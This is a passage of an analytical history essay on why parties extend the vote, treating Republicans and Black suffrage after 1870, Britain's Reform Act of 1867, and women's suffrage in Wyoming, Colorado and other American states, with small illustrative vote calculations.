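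The party did not abandon the law altogether, either. When Democrats in Congress tried to repeal the Enforcement Acts in the late 1870s, Republican President Rutherford B. Hayes vetoed their bills. Hayes was also trying to build a new Southern party around white former Whigs (the Whigs were the Democrats' main rivals before the 1850s), which would have made Black votes less important to the party.

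### The 1890 elections bill

The best chance to repair the damage came after the election of 1888. Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, but Benjamin Harrison lost the popular vote. Much as in 1869, the party held power but was at risk of losing it, and Republicans knew how many Southern seats they were losing to fraud and intimidation.

Harrison argued in his inaugural address that people in every congressional district had an equal interest in honest elections in all the others. The argument is sound in principle, since Congress makes laws for everyone. It suited the Republican Party just as well, because a Republican seat stolen in the South could lose Northern Republicans their majority.

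Representative Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts introduced a bill that would let local citizens petition a federal court to appoint supervisors for a congressional election. The supervisors would check the registration lists, watch the voting and certify the count. The House passed the bill in July 1890 by 155 votes to 149, with almost no Democratic support.

Senate Republican leaders put the bill off to pass a new tariff first. By the time they returned to it in December, the party had lost its House majority in the midterm elections, and Democrats filibustered. A group of mostly Western Republicans, who cared more about expanding the silver currency, then joined the Democrats to set the bill aside. Its supporters brought it back, but in late January the Senate dropped it for good by a single vote. Valelly stresses how close the bill came to passing.

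William Stewart of Nevada, one of the silver Republicans, had introduced the Senate's version of the Fifteenth Amendment in 1869. In January 1891 he moved to put the elections bill aside for a silver bill. Nevada had very few Black voters and many silver miners in both years. Stewart's change could have had many causes, but it shows that a politician's earlier support for a right does little to protect it.

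### When Republicans no longer needed the South

The failure of 1891 is only weak evidence that parties abandon rights they granted for electoral advantage, because most Republicans still supported the bill and had something to gain from it. The years after 1896 are a better test. In 1894 Democrats, back in power, repealed most of the federal election laws. Republicans then won large victories across the North and West, and from 1897 they held the presidency and both houses of Congress for fourteen years without needing Southern votes, but they did not restore the laws.

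Meanwhile, Southern states were disfranchising Black men with literacy tests, poll taxes and clauses that exempted men whose ancestors had been able to vote. None of these rules mentioned race, so they did not violate the amendment's literal wording. In 1869 Republicans had rejected the Radicals' broader versions of the amendment, which would have banned literacy tests. Three Black men served in the Congress of 1889–91, according to an official history from the GPO, the federal government's publisher. After 1901, none served for almost three decades.

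This is what one would expect if the party's commitment had depended on electoral advantage, but it does not prove that it depended on advantage alone. The Supreme Court had narrowed the Enforcement Acts in the 1870s, many of the Radicals were dead, and by 1897 the party would have had to win back a vote that Southern governments had already suppressed, which is harder than defending one in use. A party that had acted purely from principle in 1869 might have given up when faced with the same obstacles. Still, Republicans had the power for fourteen years to try, and whatever principle remained was not enough to make them use it.

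In the South, the party's incentive eventually reversed. Heersink and Jenkins, in *Republican Party Politics and the American South, 1865–1968*, used the race of delegates to Republican conventions from 1868 to 1952 to trace the Southern party's change from a biracial coalition to a mostly white one. Once states had disfranchised Black voters, the party won more votes where it was whiter, which gave Southern Republicans an electoral reason to push aside the Black voters whose support had built it.

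## Party manoeuvre under uncertainty: Britain's Reform Act of 1867

Britain's Conservatives gave the vote to hundreds of thousands of working men in 1867, two years before Congress passed the Fifteenth Amendment. They met only one of McConnaughy's three conditions. They had an incentive, because they had not won a majority in the House of Commons since 1841. But they had too few seats to pass a reform by themselves, and little idea how many men their bill would enfranchise, let alone how those men would vote.

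The law before 1867 dated mostly from 1832. In a borough (a town with its own MPs), men qualified mainly by occupying property worth £10 a year in rent. The counties, meaning everywhere else, had separate rules. According to Carlisle's *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, about one man in six or seven had the vote after the 1832 Act, and the 1867 Act raised this to about one in three. It did so mainly through household suffrage in the boroughs. Saunders (2011), in *Democracy and the Vote in British Politics, 1848-1867*, counts seven governments that had promised some change over the previous twenty years.

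### A party looking for a way back

The Conservatives had split in 1846 over the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain expensive. They stayed strong in the counties, but the towns were growing. In April 1857 Benjamin Disraeli, who led the party in the Commons, wrote to its overall leader, Lord Derby, "Our party is now a corpse" (quoted in McLean, *Successes and Failures of Benjamin Disraeli's Rhetoric and Heresthetics*). Disraeli thought that a bold commitment to reform might revive the party. The plan was to give the counties fifty more seats, taken from small boroughs, and to move the better-off householders of the counties into borough electorates.

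This electoral forecast, made ten years before the Act, concerns seats and boundaries. In it, Disraeli does not predict that working men will vote Conservative.

Derby preferred to wait, but when he and Disraeli were briefly in office in 1858–59, their ministers drafted a bill much like Disraeli's plan. It gave the counties the same £10 qualification as the boroughs, and required people who owned property in a town but voted in the surrounding county to vote in the town instead. Derby called this transfer of voters the keystone of the bill. Disraeli wrote to many of the party's local agents to ask how a lower qualification would affect Conservative strength.

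The Liberals made the same calculation and opposed the bill partly because the transfer would have strengthened the Conservatives in the counties, according to *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867*, a Reviews in History review of Saunders's book published with Saunders's reply. Lord John Russell, a former Liberal prime minister, defeated the bill with a motion that Liberals who agreed on little else could support. It objected to the transfer and called for more voters in the towns.

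### How the Liberals lost their own bill

In 1866 the Liberals were in power, with Russell as prime minister and William Gladstone leading in the Commons. Gladstone proposed to lower the rent threshold for voting in boroughs from £10 to £7, which he estimated would add 156,000 householders to the electorate. Few working men could vote at the time. In Rochdale, a Lancashire mill town, they made up 68 of the 1,358 voters.

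The Liberals had a majority of about 70 on paper, according to *A History of Reform Bills of 1866 and 1867*, a detailed 1868 account by Cox, a barrister sympathetic to Gladstone. But about 50 Liberals disliked the bill. Their opponents called them the Adullamites, after the biblical cave where discontented men gathered around David. Their best speaker, Robert Lowe, wanted power to stay with wealth and intellect rather than numbers.

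Disraeli let these dissidents propose the hostile amendments and then had the Conservatives support them. In June one of the dissidents, Lord Dunkellin, moved to measure the £7 threshold by rateable value instead of rent. Rateable value was the rent minus an allowance for repairs and insurance, so fewer houses would reach £7, and the bill would enfranchise about 60,000 fewer men. The allowance also varied from place to place, ranging from 15 to 50 percent across the seven parishes of Exeter. The amendment passed by 315 votes to 304, and the government resigned.

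Derby then formed a minority government. In July 1866 Disraeli suggested taking over the Liberal bill with a voting threshold of £6 in rateable value, because it would "cut the ground entirely from under Gladstone". Derby wanted to start with a set of general resolutions, which he hoped would widen the split between Radicals and moderate Liberals. In the passages McLean quotes, both men try to predict how MPs will vote, but not how the new electors will.

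### From a £6 line to household suffrage

Derby's resolutions went before the Commons in February 1867 and got a poor reception. The government replaced them with a bill that had a £6 threshold, and soon withdrew that too. On 18 March Disraeli introduced a third scheme with no value threshold. It would let a man vote in a borough if he had lived there for two years and personally paid his rates, the local taxes that supported the poor.

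The bill combined this principle with safeguards. Disraeli told the Commons that 237,000 men would qualify by paying rates, while special qualifications and second votes for better-off people would add 305,000 votes to counterbalance them. On these figures, the bill would have left the wealthier classes with more voting power than before. Almost all the safeguards had gone within four months.

| Safeguard in the March bill | What happened to it |
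|---|---|
| A second vote for householders who paid 20 shillings a year in direct taxes | The government gave it up during the second-reading debate |
| Two years' residence | The Commons cut it to one year on 2 May |
| Personal payment of rates, which excluded tenants whose landlords paid | The government accepted a Liberal amendment to make all tenants pay their own rates, and the Commons adopted it without a vote on 20 May |
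| Votes for men with degrees, savings or a learned profession | The government dropped them later in the session |

Disraeli had declared in a letter that the two-year rule was vital and that the government could not proceed without it, but the government went ahead after losing the vote on the rule.

Who proposed an amendment mattered as much as what it did. On 12 April Gladstone moved to let tenants qualify even if their landlords paid the rates. The government defeated this by 310 to 289, with the help of about 25 Adullamites and a dozen Radicals, even though the amendment would have widened the franchise. James Clay, a Radical MP and an old friend of Disraeli's, had been advising the Radicals that they would get more from a Conservative government than from their own leader. Five weeks later the government accepted an amendment from a little-known Liberal backbencher, Grosvenor Hodgkinson,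 that enfranchised many of the same tenants.

### Why nobody could count the new voters

Collecting rates from poor tenants was slow and expensive, so in many parishes the landlord paid for all his tenants at once, usually at a discount, and recovered the money through the rent. This was called compounding, and the tenants were called compounders. The arrangement was convenient for almost everyone involved, but parish officers copied the list of voters from the rate book, which had the landlord's name instead of the tenant's. In the London parish of St Giles, 4,921 compounders had homes that met the old £10 standard, but only five were registered.

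Compounding also depended on local choice. Hodgkinson told the Commons on 17 May that only 57 of England's 221 boroughs had adopted it throughout (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*). Rochdale used compounding, but nearby Oldham did not. Under the March bill, a mill worker in Oldham could have gained the vote while a man in an identical house in Rochdale was left out. The parish meeting could also change the electorate by adopting compounding.

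Hodgkinson's amendment simply abolished compounding in the boroughs. Every occupier would pay his own rates, and so every occupier's name would be in the book. Cox tried to work out the effect:

1. The boroughs had 570,704 male compounders. Of these, 94,111 had homes worth £10 or more and 476,593 had cheaper ones.
2. Some would move house, fail to pay or receive poor relief, any of which would disqualify them. Cox guessed that 50 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second would end up as new voters.
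3. That gives 47,055 + 262,126, or about 309,000 men.
4. Cox put the effect of the original bill at 118,400, so the total came to about 427,000.

The 55 percent figure is the weak point. The second group would have supplied about 167,000 voters at 35 percent and about 357,000 at 75 percent, a difference larger than the total number of householders Gladstone had proposed to add in 1866. People also disagreed about the starting point, since Cox's figure of 118,400 was about half of Disraeli's 237,000 for the same bill. Later historians estimated that Hodgkinson's amendment alone added about half a million voters.

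Even with a perfect count of householders, MPs in 1867 could not have predicted how many would get the vote. After the Act passed, many landlords and parish officers ignored the new law, while tenants elsewhere received demands for several months' rates at once. The MP for Hackney, in London, estimated that officials had served 100,000 summonses there. In 1869 a Liberal government brought compounding back, but required parishes to list the tenants as well, so that they kept the vote. The number of borough voters rose from about 515,000 in 1865–66 to over 1,250,000 in 1871. Some of that increase depended on the 1869 law, which nobody in the Commons could have foreseen in 1867.

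### Cranborne and Disraeli

Lord Cranborne, a member of Derby's cabinet and later prime minister as Lord Salisbury, did try to calculate the effect of Disraeli's proposals. He concluded that they would enfranchise far more poor men than Disraeli supposed. Cranborne resigned with two other ministers shortly before the March bill appeared. When Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment, Cranborne complained that the House had only three hours to consider a change that transformed the bill.

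Disraeli spoke at length that evening but gave no estimate of how many men the amendment would enfranchise. He presented the change as "the policy of their own measure", something the government had wanted all along and had left out only for fear of overloading the bill.

This is hard to believe. On 2 May, as Hansard records, a minister described an earlier law that helped some compounders to vote as "a bad Act". On 9 May Disraeli called the idea of repealing the compounding laws "rash counsel". On the morning of 17 May the government urgently summoned its MPs to attend for an important amendment, which suggests that it meant to oppose it. Afterwards Disraeli unsuccessfully proposed clauses that would have let landlords and tenants agree to continue compounding. Since landlords could usually dictate such agreements, Cox saw the clauses as an attempt to cancel the concession.

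The Peel Web's *Disraeli's speech on the Reform Bill* describes how Disraeli defended the bill on 15 July, the night it passed the Commons, by recounting the history of reform since 1852. He claimed that the Conservative government of 1859 had favoured household suffrage. Lord Carnarvon, who had resigned with Cranborne, contradicted him.

The Conservative minister who made the most serious forecast opposed the bill because of it, while Disraeli carried the bill without a forecast. This fits poorly with any theory in which parties extend the vote after working out that they will gain. Disraeli may still have had a general belief about working men that did not depend on their number, but there is little evidence of calculation on the franchise itself.

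### Where the party did do its sums

The evidence of partisan calculation is much better for boundaries. Since 1832 many towns had spread beyond their borough limits, and suburban residents who qualified to vote did so in the county. Most were thought likely to be Liberals, and the Conservatives depended on the counties. According to *The 1868 Boundary Act* (Spychal, 2018), both parties understood this. Russell deliberately left borough boundaries alone in the reform bills of 1852 and 1866, hoping that urban growth would gradually bring more Liberal voters into the counties. Disraeli wanted to extend the boundaries and take those voters out of the counties.

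Suppose a county has 4,900 Conservative voters and 5,100 Liberals, and the borough beside it has 3,000 Conservatives and 6,000 Liberals. The Liberals win both. A boundary change then moves 1,000 suburban voters, 700 of them Liberals, from the county into the borough. The borough stays Liberal, with 3,300 Conservatives and 6,700 Liberals. The county now has 4,600 Conservatives and 4,400 Liberals, so the Conservatives win it, although nobody has gained or lost the vote or changed their mind.

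Disraeli had the statistician Dudley Baxter and the party agent Markham Spofforth working on constituency boundaries. Baxter advised that moving enough town voters out of the counties would secure them for the Conservatives for a generation. The party's agents also expected the suburbs to dilute radical Liberalism in the town centres. Disraeli tried repeatedly to set up a boundary commission before any franchise bill, partly to delay reform, but Derby rejected the idea in September 1866 and the Commons showed little interest in February 1867.

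The boundary commission began work only after the Act had passed. Disraeli appointed sympathetic commissioners and gave them guidance intended to favour Conservative candidates. According to McLean, they reported secretly to Conservative agents before they reported to Parliament. Liberal MPs noticed that the Conservatives stood to gain, and secured a committee that changed fifteen of the most controversial proposals. Most of the rest became law in 1868, and Disraeli told Queen Victoria that the amended plan was still "a very good measure".

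Redistributing seats required a different kind of caution, because abolishing a seat antagonises the MP who holds it. Such MPs had helped to wreck the Liberal plans in 1866. Disraeli's scheme, as McLean describes it, took away only 30 seats. Seven came from boroughs that had already lost their MPs for corruption, so they had no sitting MPs to defend them. The other 23 came from small boroughs that had two members and would keep one.

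The House of Lords added another protection. Lord Cairns, a Conservative, proposed that in large cities with three MPs each elector should have only two votes. This limited vote was meant to give the Conservatives a seat in places where they were a minority. Call the Liberal share of the voters L. If the Liberals want all three seats, they must spread 2L votes over three candidates, or 2L/3 each. The Conservatives can give two candidates 1 − L each. The Liberals therefore sweep the city only if

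2L/3 > 1 − L, or L > 3/5.

The Liberals won all three seats in Birmingham even though each elector had only two votes. They did this by telling supporters in different parts of the city to vote for different pairs of candidates. Many historians have concluded that the two-vote limit failed. McLean disagrees, because the Liberals had over two-thirds of the vote there, whereas anything over half would have been enough if each elector had had three votes.

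The limited vote is also evidence of what the parties expected. It helps whichever party is in the minority in a constituency, so a party that expected household suffrage to win it the big cities would have had no reason to want the limited vote there.

This careful work did not extend to Scotland and Ireland, which had separate reform Acts in 1868. McLean finds no sign that Disraeli took an interest in how either Act would affect his party, although both gave the towns a broader franchise than England's. McLean suspects Disraeli had not consulted Conservative agents in Scotland because there were none. If so, the party estimated the electoral effects of reform where it had agents to supply the figures.

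### Tactics, crowds and twenty years of argument

Maurice Cowling's *1867: Disraeli, Gladstone and Revolution* (1967) explains the Act as the outcome of manoeuvres among party leaders in what he called a "closed world". Much of the story fits this account. In November 1866 Disraeli told Derby that a debate on the resolutions would probably break up the Liberal party. The government then resisted Gladstone but gave way to other Liberals. When Conservative MPs toasted Disraeli at their club in April 1867, they praised him as a man who had ridden a race. The minority government's immediate aim was to survive the next vote in the Commons, which did not depend on the political leanings of compounders in towns like Rochdale.

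But tactics do not explain why the parties were competing over reform, or why backing down would have been damaging. Royden Harrison gave popular pressure a larger role. In July 1866 a huge crowd broke into Hyde Park after the authorities closed it to a meeting of the Reform League, a largely working-class campaign for the vote. That autumn, meetings drew about 150,000 people in Birmingham and Leeds, 120,000 in Manchester and 130,000 in Glasgow. On 6 May 1867 the League defied a government ban and met in Hyde Park again, and the authorities did not stop it. Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment eleven days later.

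Gladstone supported the amendment as the lesser of two evils, openly telling the Commons that he feared the effect of thousands of people meeting across the country to reject what Parliament had done. Disraeli answered that threats of agitation had no influence on the government. His denial is weak evidence, since a minister who had given way to crowds would be unlikely to admit it. The timing suggests that the agitation mattered, but in the same days a deputation of about 360 people, including seventeen MPs, pledged support to Gladstone, and Disraeli may have been trying to stop the Liberals from reuniting. According to Reviews in History, Saunders judges that the League and its allies made it impossible to put reform off any longer, while Parliament decided what the reform would be. That seems about right for the bill as a whole, but the pressure may also have affected the content of Hodgkinson's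 amendment.

Saunders begins his own explanation with the failures of the previous twenty years. By the 1860s few politicians opposed all change, but they could not agree on a scheme, partly because each would produce a different electorate and help different parties. They also wanted a "resting place", a rule they could defend against the next demand. If they set the threshold at £7 or £6, someone could propose £5. Paying one's rates looked more like a principle, and many MPs believed that men who paid in person were more independent and responsible than compounders. This helps to explain why Conservatives who had rejected £7 could accept household suffrage two months into the next session. They thought they were voting for a test of character that would keep out most of the poor. By the time Hodgkinson removed the test, they had publicly committed to the principle.

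The same history also limited the Liberals. In 1859 they had voted out a Conservative government for offering too little reform and then failed to pass any themselves. Many were reluctant to vote out another Conservative government over reform.

McLean (2025) tries to explain how the same House of Commons could reject a moderate bill and then pass a radical one. The explanation draws on heresthetics, the political scientist William Riker's term for the art of winning by changing what a contest is about. The median voter argument assumes that people disagree about only one issue. If they disagree about two or more, a majority may form around an unexpected position.

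A simplified Commons shows how. Suppose it has three blocs, any two of which make a majority, and three options: no reform, a moderate Liberal bill, or household suffrage under the Conservatives. If the blocs care only about how many people vote, they might rank the options like this:

| Bloc | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicals | Household suffrage | Moderate bill | No reform |
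| Adullamites | No reform | Moderate bill | Household suffrage |
| Conservatives | No reform | Moderate bill | Household suffrage |

No reform wins. Now suppose the Conservatives come to care more about which party passes a bill than about what is in it. They put household suffrage first, because it is theirs, and the moderate Liberal bill last. Household suffrage then beats either alternative with Conservative and Radical votes, though nobody has changed their opinion of working men. (The real blocs were less tidy. The Adullamites split almost evenly on Gladstone's amendment in April.)

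McLean also makes the larger claim that Disraeli was looking for voters to whom the party could appeal on something other than the price of food, and eventually found that appeal in the British Empire. This is less convincing as an account of 1867, because McLean himself dates Disraeli's serious use of imperialism to the government of 1874–80 and notes that he showed little interest when Canada became a self-governing dominion in 1867.

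### Did the Conservatives expect to win the new voters?

Gertrude Himmelfarb, writing in 1966, took Conservative faith in the people more seriously than most historians do. In her account, Conservatives could risk a wide franchise because they thought ordinary people were naturally loyal to rank and tradition, whereas Liberals worried about whether each voter was fit to judge.

Some Conservatives thought along these lines. Disraeli told the Commons in July that the great body of the people had more sympathy with Conservative values than skilled workers did. Lowe had noticed the same hope in May. He believed the Conservatives expected the middle classes always to oppose them, and thought that "if they get to a lower class" its votes might counteract that opposition. Cox adds that the argument had considerable influence, though MPs could hardly make it openly. It partly assumed that landlords,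 employers and free beer could sway these voters.

But Disraeli gave his speech when the bill was about to pass and he needed to justify it. Earlier, most Conservative candidates had opposed any lowering of the borough qualification. In 1867 the party's leaders repeatedly reassured their followers that few men would qualify. Disraeli suggested in July that the boroughs would gain only about 300,000 voters, and other Conservatives said that working men would not take the trouble to pay their rates. That they found this reassuring suggests they did not expect these men to vote Conservative.

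A desire for credit fits better. In replying to the review, Saunders argues that the Conservatives' resistance to reform in 1832 had branded them as a party that distrusted the people. A second Liberal reform Act would have confirmed this, while a Conservative one might undo it. For that purpose the party needed to pass the bill and be seen to have passed it, but did not need to win most of the men it enfranchised. There was a similar motive among individual MPs. Lowe thought that many accepted Hodgkinson's amendment because they were tired of the subject, dreaded an election, and did not want to offend people who would probably soon be voters. (The Liberals won the election of 1868, but a wrong forecast would still have been a forecast, so the result can't show what the Conservatives had expected.)

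The county franchise is perhaps the best test of how far the Conservatives trusted poor voters. Farm labourers lived among Conservative landowners and were the obvious people to enfranchise if the party trusted deference, as Bismarck did in the same year and Chile's Conservatives did in 1874. The Act instead set a £12 line for occupiers in the counties, which kept most labourers out. The party may also have avoided the risk of a wider county franchise because it already won most county seats and had little to gain. In the large towns it was losing anyway, so extra Liberal votes would lose it few seats. This difference in risk explains the shape of the Act fairly well, even if the Conservatives did not expect the new voters to support them.

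## Pressure from existing voters: women's suffrage in the American states

American legislators considering women's suffrage could easily count the new voters, since women would roughly double the electorate in most states, whereas British MPs in 1867 could not count the householders they were enfranchising. But the American legislators did not know how women would vote. *How the Vote Was Won*, Rebecca Mead's history of the western campaigns, stresses that nobody knew until women began voting.

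The states are useful for testing explanations because they gave women the vote at different times. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, the first state laws that let women vote on some local matters date from 1838. In 1890 Wyoming became the first state with full voting rights for women. Colorado followed in 1893, and Utah and Idaho in 1896. The next state was Washington in 1910, but by 1920 thirty states had given women substantial voting rights. That year the Nineteenth Amendment barred every state from denying the vote because of sex.

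Dawn Teele thinks parties in close contests wanted women's votes, while Corrine McConnaughy thinks parties were mostly responding to men who could already vote. Politicians act from electoral interest in both accounts, but only Teele's requires them to have a view about how women would vote.

### Women as a source of new votes

In Teele's account, competition gives politicians a motive to look for new voters. The suffrage movement then provides some information about how women might vote and an organisation that could get them to the polls.

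Women are such a large group that even a slight preference for a losing party can give it a majority. If 1,000 women gain the vote and all of them use it, a party with 480 of 1,000 male votes needs 521 of theirs, or just over 52 percent. If only half of the women vote, it needs 271 out of 500, or about 54 percent. But the party that was ahead with 520 male votes now needs 481 of the 1,000 women's votes, and it could lose office if its forecast is wrong by a few points.

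Teele writes in Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that the most influential suffrage coalitions crossed class and party lines. These coalitions let suffragists tempt and threaten politicians with the prospect that many kinds of women would support whichever party took up their cause. *Remember the Ladies*, the American chapter of Teele's book *Forging the Franchise* (2018), treats growing membership of a large non-partisan suffrage organisation as a sign of such a coalition. It argues that this growth, together with competitive state legislatures, was crucial in winning politicians' support.

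A politician can tell from a movement of rich and poor, Protestant and Catholic women that women are organised, but not which party they prefer. If anything, the movement's breadth suggests that they will divide much as men do. The theory therefore seems to depend on women rewarding the party that helped them. In that case, each party has a reason to endorse suffrage before its rival does. If both endorse it, neither gains an advantage, and both must deal with a larger electorate that neither may have wanted. Close competition could therefore produce women's suffrage even if women as a group favour neither party.

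*Forging the Franchise* tests the theory with quantitative evidence from the United States, Britain and France (Aidt 2022, *Review of Forging the Franchise*). The American part compares states by how competitive their legislatures were and how many members the suffrage organisation had. If suffrage came sooner where legislatures were competitive, that would be good evidence that competition mattered, but much weaker evidence that parties were seeking women's votes, because McConnaughy also expects suffrage to follow close competition. The membership figures are also hard to interpret, since women may join a campaign because it looks likely to win.

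Suffragists may also have organised mainly where parties were already competing, which would make the two halves of Teele's theory hard to separate. *Stirring Up Suffrage Sentiment* (McCammon 2001) eases this worry somewhat. It examines when suffragists founded state associations between 1866 and 1914, and finds that political opportunities such as close party contests explained little, while suffragists' resources and arguments explained more. In Nevada, for example, an association formed in 1895 soon after Susan B. Anthony and Anna Howard Shaw had lectured across the state. But a state could have an association without a mass movement. South Carolina's suffrage organisations had at most 500 dues-paying members in the 1910s, while thousands joined in Massachusetts and New York.

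### Pressure from men who could already vote

McConnaughy doubts that many politicians saw women as a promising group of voters. Women belonged to every class, and only some earned wages. Many politicians also thought the vote belonged to the family, and expected women to vote as their husbands and fathers did, if they voted at all. If women voted that way and in the same numbers as men, a result of 480 to 520 would become 960 to 1,040. The same party would win, and both parties would have twice as many people to canvass.

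McConnaughy, in *The Woman Suffrage Movement in America* (2013), therefore looks for pressure from men who could already vote. (*Bringing Politics Back In* is the book's opening chapter.) In this process, programmatic enfranchisement, a party must believe that an organised group of existing voters wants suffrage and might desert the party over it. Unlike in strategic enfranchisement, the party does not need to forecast how women will vote. The threat must also matter to enough legislators to pass the reform, but they can come from both parties, so neither party needs a supermajority of its own.

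Suppose a district gives 4,600 votes to the Republicans, 4,400 to the Democrats and 1,000 to a third party that supports women's suffrage. If the Democrats adopt the third party's demands and attract 300 of its voters, they win by 4,700 to 4,600. The Republicans therefore have a reason to adopt those demands first, even if they expect women to split their votes evenly between the two major parties. They can also judge the size of the threat from the third party's vote count instead of relying on a lobbyist's estimate.

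Organisations of men could benefit from using their influence to support votes for women. New third parties were short of money and experienced campaigners, and a suffrage association could supply both. Unions and farm groups often had members who could not vote and whose loyalty they wanted to keep. The Farmers' Alliance, from which the Populist Party grew, admitted women, for example. McConnaughy adds that politicians had to believe the partnership was real, so a token endorsement had little effect.

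Suffragists could also try to persuade legislators one at a time, but most legislators served only a term or two, so much of this work was lost at each election. An organised group of voters would still be in the district when the next legislator took office.

Third parties could influence a legislature without controlling it. If neither major party has a majority, a few third-party members can stop a chamber from choosing its speaker. McConnaughy uses Illinois as an example of this leverage. In 1913, when Progressives held the balance of power there, the legislature passed an ordinary law, with no referendum, that let women vote for president and city offices but not for the legislators themselves. Illinois is therefore good evidence that a third party could force action, but it provides little evidence of how willing legislators were to face women at the polls.

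The same kind of threat could also lead a party to break up the opposing coalition and disfranchise some of its voters. McConnaughy notes that when Populists began to unite Black and white farmers in the South, Democrats appealed to white supremacy and took the vote from Black men. The party won back white farmers without conceding much to the Populists' demands.

### Wyoming in 1869

Wyoming was still a territory when it enfranchised women in December 1869, and its legislature could do this by ordinary law, without a referendum. Helton's *Woman Suffrage in the West* identifies William Bright as the legislator who proposed the bill. Every member of the legislature was a Democrat, while the governor, John Campbell, was a Republican whom President Grant had appointed.

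Historians still disagree about why the Democrats passed the bill. According to an exhibition by the Ninth Judicial Circuit Historical Society (2019), legislators hoped to attract women to a territory that was overwhelmingly male, and some white residents resented that Black men could vote while white women could not. The exhibition also credits Esther Morris, who soon became the first female judge in the United States, with helping the bill to pass. Another old explanation is that the Democrats expected Campbell to veto the bill and wanted to embarrass him, but he signed it.

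These motives could easily have coexisted in the same small legislature, but none fits either account very well. The party that held every seat had little need for new voters, and no third party was threatening to take its existing ones. There was also little organised movement to supply information. McCammon found that Wyoming was the only state where suffragists never founded a state association.

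The shortage of women may be a better explanation. Braun and Kvasnicka (2010), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, compared American states and territories and found that the scarcity of women was the most important factor in the West's lead. Scarcity gave legislators a reason to attract women and limited the electoral risk of letting them vote. Wyoming had roughly six men for every woman. At that ratio, a party with 520 of 1,000 male votes would stay ahead if it won 64 of the 167 women's votes, or 38 percent, compared with the 48 percent it would need if there were as many women as men. A party could accept this risk even if it expected to gain nothing.

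But the scarcity of women alone can't explain the timing. Nevada also had many more men than women, but did not give women the vote until 1914. Unlike a territory, it had to change its constitution, which required approval by two successive legislatures and by voters in a referendum.

The Democrats' attempt to repeal women's suffrage in Wyoming looks much more like partisan calculation than their support for it in 1869. Women first voted there in September 1870, and Republicans won several seats in the legislature. Many Democrats blamed women's votes. In 1871 the legislature, still under Democratic control, passed a repeal bill. Campbell vetoed it, and the attempt to override the veto failed by one vote.

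The delegates who met in 1889 to write a state constitution were eager to keep women's suffrage. Women had been voting for nearly twenty years, so a politician who wanted to disfranchise them would first have had to face them as voters.

### Colorado in 1893

Colorado's male voters had rejected women's suffrage in 1877. In 1892 the Populists, a party that drew on indebted farmers and silver miners, won the governorship. The next year the legislature passed a suffrage law and sent it to a referendum. The votes in the lower house divided like this:

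| Party | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Populists | 22 | 3 |
| Republicans | 11 | 21 |
| Democrats | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 27 |

Colorado's women's suffrage law got 56 percent of the votes cast. That was enough because the state's constitution let the legislature propose women's suffrage by a simple majority, so long as voters then approved it. The same coalition would have failed in a state that required a two-thirds majority.

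In November, voters approved the law by 35,798 to 29,451. Counties that had favoured the Populists in 1892 voted for suffrage by a majority of 6,818, while the other counties together voted against it by 471. County totals don't show how individual men voted, but these suggest that Populist voters had come to want suffrage, much as McConnaughy would expect.

In Colorado, however, most of the support in the lower house came from the Populists, rather than from a major party responding to their pressure. The Populists were a new party in a close contest, and may have hoped that the women of farming and mining families would vote for them. That would make Colorado closer to strategic enfranchisement, carried out by a third party. McConnaughy argues that third parties have other reasons to support suffrage, such as getting money and campaign workers, but a party can want these as well as votes.

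The eleven Republicans are more useful for telling the two accounts apart. Without them the bill would have failed, but their party label alone doesn't show why they supported it. If most of them represented districts where the Populists had taken Republican votes, this would support McConnaughy. If most of them thought women would help their party, it would support Teele.

Colorado was also an exception among states with strong Populist movements. A suffragist history, in a chapter reproduced as Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*, reviews seventeen referendums held between the 1870s and the early 1900s and attributes ten of them to splits in the major parties that the Populist uprising caused. Suffragists won only in Colorado and Idaho, where the parties had broken apart and every faction endorsed the reform.

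This count comes from campaigners, and what caused a referendum is partly a matter of judgement. If the count is roughly right, though, Populist pressure was much better at getting suffrage onto the ballot than at getting it passed. The two victories also fit Teele's account fairly well. When parties have split and several factions are competing, no faction wants women to remember it as an opponent.

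### How a legislator could vote yes and hope to lose

The many defeats suggest another reason legislators agreed to hold referendums. A legislator who opposed women's suffrage could please its supporters by voting to hold a referendum, then rely on male voters to reject the measure.

Take a legislator whose vote decides whether a suffrage bill goes to the voters. Voting no has a cost *c*, because it angers organised supporters of suffrage. If women gain the vote, the legislator pays a larger cost *k*. Let *p* be the chance that the referendum passes. Voting yes has an expected cost of *pk*, so the legislator votes yes if

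*pk* < *c*, or *p* < *c*/*k*.

Suppose *c* is 2 and *k* is 10. The legislator will vote yes if the referendum has less than a 20 percent chance of passing. Two wins in seventeen is about 12 percent, so the expected loss from a yes vote is about 1.2. With no referendum, *p* is 1 and the loss from a yes vote is 10, so the same legislator votes no.

Extra stages make the first vote even less consequential. According to McCammon, Pennsylvania required approval from two consecutive legislatures, which met only every other year, and then from the voters, while Delaware required only a single vote of the legislature. If each of Pennsylvania's three stages had a 50 percent chance of success, a reform would have a one in eight chance of passing them all. Yet Delaware, despite its simpler process, had still not given women full voting rights when the Nineteenth Amendment took effect. One pair of states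 proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that an easier process produces more support. Some legislators may be willing to vote for a reform only because the process is difficult.

Some legislators may have voted for suffrage bills that needed a referendum because they expected voters to defeat them, which is a problem for any study that uses legislative votes to measure support for suffrage. A better test would compare how the same legislators voted on a bill that needed a referendum and on one that took effect immediately. If many supported only the first, they were probably relying on voters to defeat it, though some might sincerely have believed that voters should decide such a large change.

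Relying on voters could also fail, as it did in 1915, when New York's men rejected women's suffrage. They approved it in 1917. Teele credits suffragists' precinct-by-precinct work with reversing the result in New York City. The reform won by about 104,000 votes in the city and about 102,000 statewide, so it would have failed without the city's majority. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, had stayed neutral in the second campaign. New York is probably one of the better cases for Teele's argument, because its suffrage movement was large, reached many working-class women and had shown that it could mobilise a city.

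### What changed among voters

Referendums also make it harder to dismiss public attitudes as a cause of reform. McConnaughy argues that a change in attitudes is not enough to change the law unless it gives politicians an electoral incentive. That seems reasonable for legislators, who have seats to protect, but in a referendum, ordinary men's beliefs about women could affect the result directly.

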